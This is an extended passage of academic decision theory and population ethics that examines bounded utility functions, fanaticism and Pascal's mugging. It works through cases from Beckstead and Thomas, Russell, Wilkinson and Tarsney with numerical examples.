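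The case depends on a correlation in which the even chance succeeds in exactly the state where the distant lives exist. If its success were independent of them, the agent would have a one in four chance of adding N lives to an otherwise empty world, and would prefer the even chance to the long shot. Correlations like this could easily arise in practice. For example, a project to settle other planets might succeed only if the universe is friendly to life, in which case there are probably many other civilisations too.

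### Lingering doubt

A second case from Beckstead and Thomas, "Lingering doubt", involves past lives rather than a distant galaxy. The people of Utopia live extremely well, and their historians have good evidence that past generations did too. But the historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that some earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. The Utopians can choose a policy that modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are true, or one that gives a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

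Suppose the conspiracy theory has a probability of one in a million. If the records are true, the background is worth 50k lives, where k = 10¹⁰. If they are false, good and bad cancel out and the total is zero. One policy helps 10 billion people if the records are true, and the other helps ten people if they are false. Each person helped gains a hundredth of a life. On the exponential curve, the first policy's expected gain is about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ and the second policy's is 10⁻¹⁷. The agent therefore chooses to help ten people in a world that almost certainly isn't the real one, rather than 10 billion people who almost certainly exist in a good world.

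Neither benefit is large compared with k, so the choice depends on the slope of the curve, which is steep if the past was terrible and almost flat if it was good. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that bounded utility, which people adopt to avoid chasing tiny probabilities, sometimes leads agents to take long shots anyway. The hyperbolic agent does much better here, choosing the policy for everyone unless the recorded past is worth more than about 3 × 10¹⁷ lives.

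### The curves that ignore a sure background

An agent's rankings survive every sure addition only if its utility curve looks the same from any starting point, apart from a change of unit and zero. The slope must then change by the same factor over every step of a given length, which leaves three kinds of curve:

- If the slope never changes, the curve is a straight line, with no ceiling and no floor.
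- If it shrinks as value rises, the curve is the exponential 1 − e^(−n/k), which has a ceiling but no floor.
- If it grows as value rises, the curve is e^(n/k), which has a floor but no ceiling.

No increasing utility function that ranks gambles the same way from every baseline is bounded both above and below. Decision analysts know this invariance from choices about money. *A Measure of Decision Flexibility* (2013) calls it the "delta property" and includes a theorem that an agent with a smooth, increasing utility function has it if and only if −u″/u′, the standard measure of risk aversion, is constant. *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (2018) states that the sure sum a risk-averse agent would accept in place of a gamble is independent of initial wealth only if utility is exponential.

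Russell uses the exponential curve −2⁻ⁿ to show why utility can't have a floor. An agent with this curve prefers one happy life for sure to a coin toss between none and two. By Background Independence, it must have the same preference when every outcome is one life worse, so it prefers an empty world to a toss between one unhappy life and one happy life. This step can be repeated indefinitely, so the curve must keep bending downwards and can never level off. Russell also proves a more general result that doesn't assume expected utility. A version of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, together with Background Independence and some weaker assumptions, implies fanaticism about good outcomes, bad outcomes, or both.

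Anyone who bounds a utility function therefore has to choose between giving it a lower bound and keeping decisions independent of past lives, such as those in ancient Egypt. An agent with an exponential utility function can ignore those lives, but its utility has no lower bound, so a large enough threat can make it give up everything. Letting past lives affect decisions seems the smaller fault.

### When the background is uncertain

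The exponential curve also ignores many uncertain backgrounds. Let X be the number of lives that an option adds and B the background. If they are independent, then

average of e^(−(X + B)/k) = average of e^(−X/k) × average of e^(−B/k)

The last factor is the same for every option, so it can't change the ranking as long as it is finite. This is why the distant-galaxy case is a problem for the exponential agent only if it includes a correlation. Conversely, under expected utility, an agent that ignores independent risks with an average of zero must also ignore sure additions, so its utility function must be linear or exponential.

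Wilkinson shows that some independent backgrounds still pose a problem for everyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose a safe option adds value v for sure, and a risky one adds a vast amount V with a tiny probability ε. For any target total value of the world, the safe option makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if the background falls short by v or less. The risky option makes the difference if it succeeds and the background falls short by V or less. If the agent's uncertainty about the background is spread widely enough, the background is so unlikely to land within v of the target that the risky option is more likely to reach it, whatever the target is.

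Almost all decision theorists accept stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it has a better chance of reaching every level of value. So given this background uncertainty about ancient Egypt, the agent must choose the risky option, even if it would choose the safe one if it knew the background value was zero.

Wilkinson's argument also affects the exponential curve. The argument works if the background follows a Laplace distribution, which is peaked in the middle with long tails, and has a scale of at least v/ε. An exponential agent refuses the risky option at every V only if v/ε is at least k, and with a Laplace background that wide, the average of e^(−B/k) is infinite. Both options then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent can't use expected utility to rank them. An independent background is certain to leave the exponential agent's ranking unchanged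 only if its chance of being terrible is small enough.

This matters for the defence against muggers because people are uncertain about the rest of the universe. Wilkinson reports Christian Tarsney's argument that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is already wide enough to favour many risky options with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and probably some with much lower chances. For any given background, though, there is some probability below which the risky option no longer dominates. This threshold falls as the agent's uncertainty widens, but a ceiling on utility can still protect the agent below it, so Wilkinson's conclusion that rejecting fanaticism gains little goes too far.

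Wilkinson's "Indology objection" is aimed at people who accept Background Independence but reject fanaticism. Suppose such a person is unsure how good life was in the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less well than Egypt. They know that if they spent years finding out exactly, they would judge the risky option no better than the safe one, whatever they found. Yet until they do the research, stochastic dominance requires them to prefer the risky option. An agent whose utility has a ceiling and a floor avoids this inconsistency, because its verdict after the research depends on what it finds. Russell points out that fanaticism itself conflicts with the principle behind the objection, that an option can't be better now if it would be no better whatever one learned.

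### Whether fanatics can claim separability

The natural explanation for all these cases is that bounded utility violates separability, the principle that the ranking of options doesn't depend on people and events they leave unaffected. In its full form, the principle holds that X is better than Y if and only if X with B is better than Y with B, for any background B, even one that is uncertain or correlated with the options. Total utilitarians who maximise expected value seem to satisfy this principle, which looks like a strong argument for fanaticism.

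Russell shows that the full principle contradicts stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters and that number has no limit. His proof uses a St Petersburg gamble W, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives, and two more gambles, X and Y, that depend on an extra coin toss. Gamble X creates 1 happy life if the coin lands heads, and one fewer than twice the number from W if it lands tails. Gamble Y swaps these two outcomes.

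Taken alone, X creates 1 life with probability ½, 3 with probability ¼ and 7 with probability ⅛. That is always one life fewer than W at the same probability, so W is better than X, and by the same reasoning better than Y. Now imagine one gamble in this galaxy and another in a distant one. By separability, two copies of W are better than X and Y together. But however the coins land, X and Y together create

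1 + (2W − 1) = 2W

lives, exactly as many as two copies of W. So two copies of W would have to be better than themselves.

Fanatics therefore also face a strange dependence on distant galaxies, since their choice between W and X can depend on whether someone far away is playing a related game. Beckstead and Thomas had said that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, and that they objected to the dramatic ones that timidity requires. Russell is unsure how to draw that line, and thinks that once the general principle has failed, intuitions about particular cases deserve less trust. A version of the principle limited to backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes is consistent and would still support fanaticism. But the reason for accepting it, that distant events are irrelevant, is equally a reason for accepting the full principle.

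Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, accepts Russell's proof and also finds the finite version too weak. It would let a present choice depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game. He proposes that separability holds whenever the background is independent of the options. Russell's gambles are correlated with each other, so this principle avoids the contradiction. The argument from widely spread backgrounds still works, and with stochastic dominance it leads to fanaticism.

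Wilkinson justifies stopping at independence with a new principle. Suppose that, whatever the exact value of the background, learning it would leave the agent with the same two options, shifted up or down by a constant, and the agent would reach the same verdict on them. Then, he argues, the agent should reach that verdict now. The shift doesn't change the differences in value between outcomes, which he takes to be what matters. If the background is correlated with the options, learning its value would also change the odds of the options' outcomes, so the principle doesn't apply.

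This position is coherent, but it weakens the case against bounded utility in two ways. First, Wilkinson's principle doesn't apply to the distant-galaxy case, because the background there is correlated, so a critic has to rely on intuition alone. Second, an agent with a ceiling and a floor never satisfies the principle's condition across all shifts, because a large enough shift changes some of the agent's verdicts. A defender of bounded utility can reply that the distance to the ceiling is a relevant difference, which leaves the critic with only the plain Egyptology objection to that reply. The principle also has a serious drawback. Wilkinson notes that, together with stochastic dominance, it implies almost every verdict of expected value theory, which leaves hardly any room for caution about risk.

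### A separate ceiling for each region

Full separability is consistent with stochastic dominance if we drop the assumption that enough good in one place can always make up for a loss in another. In a simple model from Russell, utility is the sum of two bounded functions, one for the value of nearby events and one for the value of distant events. Distant events then add the same amount to both options in each state, so the agent takes the even chance in the distant-galaxy case. Total utility is still bounded, so the agent isn't a fanatic.

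The difficulty is that total value now depends on where people live. With a hyperbolic curve and k = 10¹⁰ for each region, 100 billion people in one galaxy have a total value of 0.91. Splitting the same people evenly between two galaxies raises it to 1.67, although nobody is better off.

Nor can every region have the same ceiling if the number of regions is unlimited, because a mugger could promise happy lives in more and more of them. The ceilings have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and so some regions must count for far less than others. One of Russell's own examples puts individuals in an order and gives each a smaller weight than the one before, but it is hard to see what could justify any particular order. (MacAskill's theory confines the dependence to similar lives instead of nearby ones.)

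### Counting only the difference one makes

Another repair keeps the curve and moves the baseline. In each possible state of the world, the agent subtracts the value that the world would have had if it had done nothing, and applies the bounded curve to what is left:

EU = Σ p(state) × u(value with the act − value without it)

The ancient Egyptians and the distant galaxy cancel out. In the galaxy case, the even chance has an expected utility of nearly 0.5, far above the long shot's 5 × 10⁻¹³. In Utopia, the agent helps everyone alive. The agent's threshold for refusing the mugger also stays where it was set, however many people live elsewhere. Its utility function can have a lower bound as well as an upper one.

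Beckstead and Thomas refer readers to objections that Greaves and co-authors raised in 2022. Those authors were discussing risk aversion about the difference one makes, but the objections extend to all timid views. A simple example shows how such an agent can choose an option that is worse by stochastic dominance. Suppose a trillion happy people will exist in another galaxy if a coin lands heads, and nobody if it lands tails. The agent can

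- leave that alone and add a billion happy lives here, or
- switch the result, so that the trillion exist on tails instead of heads, and add a billion and one lives here.

Switching gives the world the same even chance of a trillion extra people, plus one more life for certain. But measured as a difference, switching is a gamble that gains or loses about a trillion lives. On the symmetric hyperbolic curve with k = 10¹⁰, the gain and loss nearly cancel, so switching has an expected utility of about 0.00001, while leaving things alone has 0.09. The agent therefore gives up a life to avoid being responsible for a loss, even though switching adds no risk for the world as a whole.

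Groups of such agents can also defeat their own aims. Suppose 1,000 of them each choose between saving 10 billion people for sure and an independent even chance of saving a trillion. Each prefers the sure thing, and together they save 10 trillion. If they had all gambled, they would almost certainly have saved between 450 and 550 trillion. An agent with the same utility curve who made all 1,000 choices as a single decision would gamble every time.

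A mugger can exploit the same weakness by returning with a second promise. An agent who applies its bounded utility function to the whole world will pay little for it while the first promise still stands. But if the agent applies the function only to the difference its choice makes, it treats the first promise as part of what would happen anyway, so it starts again from zero and pays the full price at every visit.

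Another baseline counts only the agent's causal future, the events it could still affect in principle. This excludes ancient Egypt and any galaxy too distant to reach, but the baseline changes as time passes. Suppose a hyperbolic agent with k = 10¹⁰ expects to save 100 billion people this year. Next year it will choose between saving 10 billion for sure and an even chance of saving a trillion. Planning now, it includes this year's rescues in the total and intends to gamble. Next year those rescues will be in the past and no longer count, so it will take the sure thing, although it has learned nothing new.

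## Saving lives in very large worlds

Critics often complain that an agent applying its ceiling to the value of the whole world will stop caring about saving lives if the universe is big enough. On the hyperbolic curve n/(n + k), with k = 10¹⁰, saving a million people in an otherwise empty world adds about 10⁻⁴ to utility. Saving them in a world that already holds 10¹⁴ good lives adds only about 10⁻¹², a hundred million times less. On the exponential curve, saving them in the larger world adds about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁷.

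### Small additions and indifference

The agent may still care about saving lives even when doing so adds this little utility. Utility has no natural unit, so an addition of 10⁻¹² is small only in comparison with what the agent's other options would add. If those options also save lives, the large background population shrinks their additions too. In a world of 10¹⁴ lives, saving two million people adds almost exactly twice as much utility as saving one million. When there is no risk, an agent whose utility curve never stops rising will always save the larger number.

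On the hyperbolic curve, a larger population even makes the agent more willing to gamble on saving more people. In a world of 10¹⁴ lives, it chooses between saving 10 billion people and taking a chance on saving more almost as if it were maximising the expected number saved.

The complaint is literally true only if utility reaches its ceiling, as it does on the cut-off line. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) considers giving maximal utility to every outcome at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives. Above that level, an agent choosing under risk would place no value on saving more lives, which Tarsney finds not at all plausible.

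### When the size of the world depends on luck

A large background reduces the value of every option equally only if the agent knows how large the background is. Tarsney's example is a choice between saving a life and slightly reducing the risk of human extinction. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, saving the life will probably add little utility, because the world will already be near the upper bound. Preventing extinction moves the world from low utility to high utility, so it keeps nearly all its value.

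Suppose that humanity's future will hold 10¹⁴ good lives unless it goes extinct, that the chance of extinction is one in 100,000, and that there are no other lives in the background. On the hyperbolic curve, saving one life for sure has an expected gain of about 10⁻¹⁵, nearly all of it from the unlikely case in which humanity dies out and the saved life is one of very few. The agent would therefore let someone die to reduce the risk of extinction by slightly more than one in 10¹⁵. An agent with no ceiling, who values 10¹⁴ lives at 10¹⁴ times one life, would require a reduction of one in 10¹⁴, so in this case the ceiling makes the agent willing to act on a probability ten times smaller.

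Tarsney proves that the underlying difficulty also arises without bounded utility. An agent might always prefer some fixed improvement in every possible outcome, such as one more life saved, to a one in n chance of a much larger gain. If it starts with n equally likely states and n + 1 improvements in each, it will accept a trade that removes n + 1 improvements from one state and adds one to every state. It will then accept the same trade for each of the other states in turn. After n trades it has n improvements for certain, where it began with n + 1. So no agent can always prefer the sure improvement, unless its preferences are circular, some outcome can't be improved, or it doesn't always prefer a better sure outcome to a worse one. An agent that doesn't always prefer the sure improvement need not prefer the one in n chance, because it may have no preference either way, and Tarsney favours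 a view that permits such gaps.

### Weighing lives against something outside the total

The size of the addition does matter when the agent compares lives with something whose value the background doesn't reduce. Suppose the agent values its own money separately and would pay up to $5,000 to save a life in an empty world. On the hyperbolic curve, one more life among N others adds about k/(N + k)² to utility, and the most the agent would pay to save it falls in proportion.

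| Good lives already in the world | Most the hyperbolic agent pays to save one more | Most the exponential agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 billion | $1,250 | $1,839 |
| 100 billion | $41 | 23 cents |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.005 cents | Effectively nothing |

So the hyperbolic agent in the largest of these worlds would pay at most $50 to save a million people. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, and if most of their lives were good, those lives alone would bring the price of a life down to around $41. This is a much more serious objection than the figure of 10⁻¹² alone.

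Promises raise the same problem. If keeping a promise counts as much as ten lives in an empty world, and its weight is fixed, then it counts as much as a billion lives in a world of 10¹⁴ lives. Giving another value, such as knowledge, its own bounded curve doesn't help, because knowledge still gains weight relative to lives as the population grows, even if nobody knows less than before.

The obvious repair is for the agent to convert its money and its promises into an equivalent number of lives, add them to the total, and apply the bounded function to the sum. The price of a life then stays at about $5,000 in every world, because the value of the money and the value of the life shrink by the same proportion. A utilitarian does this already, since the agent's own welfare is part of the total. The repair is harder to accept for someone who thinks that promises and lives have no common measure,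 or that the duty to keep a promise doesn't belong in a sum of good things.

### The mugger in a crowded world

With N good lives in the background, the hyperbolic agent's refusal threshold is s/(N + s + k), so its defence against the mugger weakens as N grows. When N is large, the value of the sure rescue falls roughly in proportion to 1/N², while the most a promise can add, the distance to the ceiling, falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. On the exponential curve both shrink by the same factor, e^(−N/k), so the threshold stays at about s/k. Lowering k can't restore the hyperbolic agent's defence, because its threshold is below s/N whatever the value of k.

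Tarsney and Thomas estimate how many beings with welfare have lived on Earth. They assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year, which gives a total of 6.6 × 10¹⁷. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting the mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces their total to the equivalent of about 10¹³ humans. The table shows the thresholds that would follow if every life in the count were as good as an ordinary human life.

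| Background | N | Threshold for $5,000 (one life) | Threshold for $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Past humans | 10¹¹ | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Past mammals, weighted | 10¹³ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Past mammals, counted equally | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Past vertebrates | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |

With the weighted mammals as the background, a mugger who asks for $5 is right at the threshold if we give his promise the same credence as Pascal does in Bostrom's story. He wins easily with either of the last two backgrounds.

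But the curve depends on total welfare, and a large number of animals need not have a large total. Tarsney and Thomas think most were small, short-lived creatures whose average welfare was probably close to zero and may well have been negative. If the good and bad in the animals' lives cancelled out exactly, N would be zero and the animals would make no difference.

A negative total is worse for the defence than a positive one. Suppose the agent uses the symmetric curve with a floor, n/(k + |n|), and the background is as bad as 10¹³ good lives are good. The threshold credence for giving up one life is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 10⁻¹³ for an equally large good background. The curve bends upwards below zero, so the agent seeks risk there. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, it will give up a life for a promise of 10¹³ lives, which would bring the world back to about zero. An agent with an unbounded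 utility function would require 10¹⁶.

All this assumes that the money would otherwise have saved lives. If the agent would have spent it on itself, and values that spending separately from the total, more good lives in the background strengthen the defence instead of weakening it. The more good lives there already are, the less utility the mugger can offer, but the money is worth just as much to the agent. For an agent who values $5 at a thousandth of a life in an empty world, the threshold rises from 10⁻¹³ in that world to 10⁻⁹ in one with 10¹⁴ good lives.

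### When bounded theories agree with additive ones

A theory is additive if the value of a world is a sum of separate contributions from each life in it. Total utilitarianism is additive, unlike the average view. Tarsney and Thomas show that many non-additive theories rank options the same way as some additive theory when the background population is large enough.

The average view is the simplest case. Adding n people with welfare w to N people whose average is c raises the average by n(w − c)/(N + n). If N is much larger than n, this is almost exactly n(w − c)/N. Since N is the same for every option, the agent in effect adds up how far each new person is above or below c. This is critical-level utilitarianism, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a set level. Variable value theories, which limit how much value extra people can add, converge to the same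 view as N grows.

For the convergence to hold, the average welfare of the background must stay fixed as the background grows. For theories that subtract a penalty for inequality, the whole distribution of welfare must stay fixed, and the penalty must vary smoothly with it. These theories then converge to prioritarianism. One exception is a theory that gives the worst-off person the most weight and multiplies the weight by a constant factor below 1 for each better-off person. In a large world, it gives almost absolute priority to the worse off. It can imply that adding one excellent life makes things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it, a result that Tarsney and Thomas call crazy.

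They also prove a stronger agreement, about how much better one option is than another, which extends to gambles. If two prospects have finitely many possible outcomes and the background is sure to be large enough, both theories agree about which has the higher expected value.

The same test applies to a bounded function of total welfare, and the result depends on how the function's slope changes. On the hyperbolic curve, the slopes at N and N + n become nearly equal as N grows, so the agent comes to rank gambles as a total utilitarian does. On the exponential curve, the slope falls by the same factor, e^(−n/k), over any stretch of n lives, however large N is. The exponential agent can therefore ignore a sure background, but for the same reason its rankings never converge to the total utilitarian's.

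The required size of the background depends on the options, so in a finite world the mugger can always name a number too large for the approximation to hold. The hyperbolic agent still refuses him if its credence is below about s/N, but in most other choices it behaves like the unbounded agent that the ceiling was supposed to replace.

To show what this means in practice, Tarsney and Thomas ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. They suppose that 10 billion people are alive now, that survival would add 10¹⁷ people with twice their welfare, that the risk is 50%, and that the background's average welfare is zero. For a reduction in risk of one in 100 million, the average view then approves a sacrifice of about

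- 0.000002% of everyone's welfare, with no background
- 0.004%, with a background of 10¹³
- 20%, with a background of 10²⁰.

Under critical-level utilitarianism, 20% is acceptable in all three cases. A bounded function of the total would behave differently here, because a background with an average of zero adds nothing to the total, so the agent stays at the same point on the function's curve.

Tarsney and Thomas are confident that the background is much larger than the present population, but less sure that it is larger than the number of people we could ever affect. The universe seems to be at least 100 times the size of the part that anyone from Earth could reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it is probably beyond our influence.

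### Not knowing how good the world is

Nobody knows the total value of the universe, and this uncertainty by itself pushes agents towards maximising expected value. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) starts with a gamble that saves two lives if a fair coin lands heads and loses one life if it lands tails. For any target for the total value of the world, the gamble helps to reach it if the coin lands heads and the background value (the value of everything else) falls short by no more than two lives. The gamble does harm if the coin lands tails and the background value reaches the target with less than one life to spare. The range of background values where the gamble helps is therefore twice as wide as the range where it harms.

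If the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of two over a stretch of three lives, the gamble raises the chance of reaching each target and so stochastically dominates doing nothing. Every agent who maximises the expectation of a bounded, increasing utility function must then take it, however sharply the function curves.

Tarsney's general result requires the background to be independent of the options and to have tails that thin out no faster than exponentially. If the background's spread is wide enough, an option that saves more lives in expectation then dominates one that saves fewer. The spread needn't be large when the stakes are small. In one example, the agent is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of zero. An option loses one life with probability one half and saves two with probability p. It has higher expected value than doing nothing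 when p is above 0.25, and dominates doing nothing when p is above about 0.252.

Long shots need much better odds to dominate than to have the higher expected value. If the prize is 2,000 lives instead of two, the option has the higher expected value when p is above 0.00025, but it dominates only when p is above about 0.003, twelve times as high. When the alternative is saving one life for sure, Tarsney finds a probability below which no prize is large enough for the gamble to dominate. That probability is roughly one divided by the spread of the background, measured in lives. He thinks the spread is at least a billion, and probably much more, because nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe.

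This means that agents with very different curves will agree in ordinary choices, but it also weakens the defence against muggers. Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a scale ρ much larger than k, and the agent uses the symmetric hyperbolic curve. A saved life matters mainly if the total lies within a few multiples of k of zero, where the curve is steep. The chance of that is roughly k/ρ, and the life then adds roughly 1/k to utility, so k cancels and the expected gain is about 1/ρ. A large enough promise, if kept, adds about 1 on average, so the refusal threshold for s lives is about s/ρ. Once again, no choice of k can raise it above that. With ρ = 10¹⁷, the threshold for one life is about 10⁻¹⁷, so a mugger whose promise has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ can persuade the agent not to save a life.

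Uncertainty lessens the problem of money outside the total. If ρ is 10¹⁴, the agent pays about 50 cents to save a life, 10,000 times as much as it would if it knew that the world held 10¹⁴ good lives. That is still far too little, but the price is now inversely proportional to the spread instead of to its square.

### Infinite worlds

The universe may be infinite, in which case the complaint about indifference can be true. If it contains infinitely many good lives and their total value is infinite, utility is already at its upper bound. Saving a million people leaves the total infinite, so it adds no utility. If the universe also contains infinite suffering, the total may be undefined, because it depends on the order in which one adds up the lives.

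A total utilitarian with an unbounded utility function has the same problem, since infinity plus a million is still infinity. Tarsney doesn't solve it, but he argues that infinite worlds are at least as much a problem for expected value reasoning as for reasoning from stochastic dominance. Infinite worlds are therefore a weak reason to prefer unbounded utility to bounded utility.

A ceiling on utility can help an agent compare options when the universe may be infinite. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the universe is infinite and that its total value is positive. If the agent is right, every option's utility equals the ceiling, so this possibility adds the same finite amount to each option's expected utility. The remaining 1% decides the choice, and the agent still prefers to save more lives. Without a ceiling, every option would have infinite expected utility. But even with a ceiling, an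 agent that valued its money separately from that total would pay only a hundredth as much to save a life as it would if it were certain the universe was finite. And if the total might be undefined, the agent can't calculate an expected utility at all.

Tarsney and Thomas suggest a way to compare infinite worlds that differ only in a finite part. An infinite background is the limit that their theorems approach, so an agent who holds a non-additive theory could use its additive counterpart to evaluate the part that she can affect. On the average view, she would still have to define the average welfare of an infinite population, which is difficult. For the hyperbolic curve, the counterpart is total utilitarianism, which has no ceiling, so the mugger wins. With the exponential curve, the agent makes the same choices whatever the size of the background, provided that the background is certain.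 She can therefore keep applying the same curve, with its ceiling, to the lives at stake.

Another option is to count only the events that the agent could still affect. According to Tarsney and Thomas, the part of the universe we could reach contains about 20 billion galaxies, so the total should be finite. They object that this abandons the aim of improving the world as a whole. An act could improve the agent's own future while making the universe worse, and it is hard to see why that improvement should count in the act's favour. The restriction can also lead agents with the same theory to work against each other, just as it can lead one agent to act against its own earlier plans. And it may not shrink the background population enough. Most choices will hardly change how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate that these animals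 include at least 10¹² mammals or 10¹⁴ vertebrates.

Giving people less weight the further away they are in time would also keep the total finite. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this approach and acknowledges that philosophers consider it ridiculous. If each generation's utility is at most M and each generation counts for 99% as much as the one before, the sum can never exceed 100M. Saving a life would then always add something to the total, but a life saved 70 generations from now would count for only about half as much as one saved today.

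MacAskill's theory instead limits value by the variety of experience. Forethought states that it gives every infinite universe a finite value and can rank many infinite worlds that total utilitarianism treats as equal, because it counts a world with a wider range of good experiences as better. But the theory may not support saving a life if infinitely many people elsewhere already live almost exactly the same life, because saving it would add little or nothing to the variety.

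## Testing the bound on ordinary gambles

A ceiling on utility is supposed to make an agent refuse tiny chances of enormous gains, but it also affects gambles that are very likely to succeed. Once a payoff's utility is near the ceiling, the agent won't accept even a slight extra risk to make the payoff much larger, so it turns down some gambles that seem well worth taking.

### The devil's deals

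In Beckstead and Thomas's deathbed story, each of the devil's 50,000 swaps multiplies the years of happy life on the ticket by ten and the probability that the ticket works by 0.999. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, yet after 693 of them the ticket is more likely to fail than to work.

Suppose the dying person's utility for n extra years is 1 − e^(−n/k), with k = 1,000 years.

| Swaps made | Years on the ticket | Probability that it works | Expected utility |
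|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.0950 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.6302 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.9960 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 0.9950 |

The person accepts the deal for 10,000 years and refuses the one for 100,000. The devil can't make the fifth deal acceptable by adding more years, because at a probability of 0.995 no ticket can have an expected utility above 0.9950.

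On this curve, a person refuses the next swap once their ticket offers more than about 6.9 times k years. On the hyperbolic curve the limit is about 900 times k, so someone with that curve and the same k goes on to a million years. With the exponential curve and k = 1 billion years, the person stops at the ticket that gives ten billion years with a probability just over 0.99. *Tiny probabilities of great value* mentions this ticket as one the person could have kept instead of trading on to near-certain death.

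### Timid, fanatical or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of prospects must have at least one of three faults. It may be fanatical. It may be non-transitive, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C. Or it may be timid, which they define as follows:

*By any standard of what counts as a slight drop in probability, there are a finite payoff x and a probability p such that getting x with probability p is no worse than getting any finite payoff y, however large, with some slightly lower probability q.*

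Suppose a theory is not timid. Then, by some standard of a slight drop in probability, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for the drop. Starting from a payoff x for certain, there is a better prospect with a slightly lower probability, a still better one with a probability slightly lower than that, and so on. Finitely many steps bring the probability down to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is fanatical in that it ranks a minute chance of something vast above x for certain. If each step cuts the probability by 0.1%, it takes about 36,800 steps to reach the probability of 10⁻¹⁶ that Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger.

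An agent that maximises expected utility ranks prospects by a single number, so its ranking is always transitive. It must therefore be either timid or fanatical, and a bound on its utility function makes it timid.

The phrase "by any standard" makes timidity a strong condition. Suppose the devil asks for only a millionth of the ticket's probability instead of a thousandth. With k = 1,000 years, a person with the exponential curve who already has 14,000 years would still refuse, however many years the devil offered. A person with the hyperbolic curve would do the same once they had about a billion years.

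How bad it is to refuse the fifth deal depends on how much the extra years are worth. To the person in the table, taking the deal would be a small mistake, since it lowers expected utility by only about a thousandth, and each later swap would lower it by another thousandth of what was left. This valuation is right if a life of 10,000 years is already about as good as a life can be. Someone who thinks that 100,000 years would be nearly ten times as good will see the refusal as a serious error.

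### One more second of misery

In the devil's deals, the person at least gives up some years to avoid a greater risk of dying that night. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a choice in which the larger payoff is exactly as likely as the smaller one. A fair coin decides what happens:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

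If 10¹⁰ years brings a person close enough to the ceiling, the other 10⁸⁰ or so add less utility on heads than the extra second takes away on tails. The person then prefers A. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as an implausibly extreme aversion to risk, because B offers vastly more happy years on average. (The lollipop case against a floor is the mirror image of this one.)

Whether a bounded agent prefers A depends on its utility curve. Suppose a second of misery takes away as much utility as the first extra second of happy life adds, which is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ when k = 1,000 years. The table gives the number of years on heads beyond which no further increase can make up for the extra second of misery on tails.

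| Curve | Years on heads |
|---|---|
| Cut-off line | 1,000 |
| Exponential | About 24,000 |
| Hyperbolic | About 3 × 10¹³ |

In the example, a person with the exponential curve chooses A and a person with the hyperbolic curve chooses B. But if A offered 10¹⁴ years instead of 10¹⁰, the second person would choose A too.

With a curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly, the problem arises much later. One example is the two-parameter curve, 1 − (1 + n/k)^(−a), with a = 0.1 and k = 100 years. Its ceiling is worth 1,000 first extra years of life, the same as on the other curves, so it protects about as well against muggers. But the second of misery becomes decisive only after about 10¹⁰⁷ years, and the person accepts 26 of the devil's swaps before stopping. The drawback is that the curve bends sooner, so 80 extra years count for only 57 times as much as one, compared with 74 times on the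 hyperbolic curve.

No choice of curve removes the problem altogether. If utility has a ceiling, and an extra second of misery always lowers it by some fixed amount, then beyond some number of happy years, adding any number of further years raises utility by less than that second lowers it. A defender has to say either that such a long life can hardly be improved, or that a rational person may be this cautious about improving it. The first answer seems better here, since B doesn't make the long life less likely.

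### Why the raffle is a harder test

A defender can also excuse refusing the fifth deal on the grounds that 10,000 years of life is such an enormous good that even a 0.1% smaller chance of it is a real loss. This excuse does not apply to the raffle. Each change in that series saves one fewer life in an outcome with a 0.1% chance and ten times as many lives in an outcome 99 times as likely. An agent that refuses a change does so to save one more life in an outcome that will almost certainly not occur. Even a hyperbolic agent with k = 10¹⁰, which prefers the last raffle in the series to the first, refuses one of the changes between them.

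Any transitive theory that avoids fanaticism leads to the same kind of refusal. Such a theory is timid, so for some payoff of x lives, it ranks a probability p of that payoff no lower than a slightly smaller probability q of any other payoff. Suppose we split p into q and the small remainder, p − q. At each step, we multiply the payoff in the q part by ten and subtract one life from the payoff in the remainder. After x steps, the remainder yields nothing and the agent has a probability q of a vast payoff. If every step were an improvement, this final prospect would be better than the original, which contradicts the theory's ranking, so the theory must deny that at least one step is an improvement.

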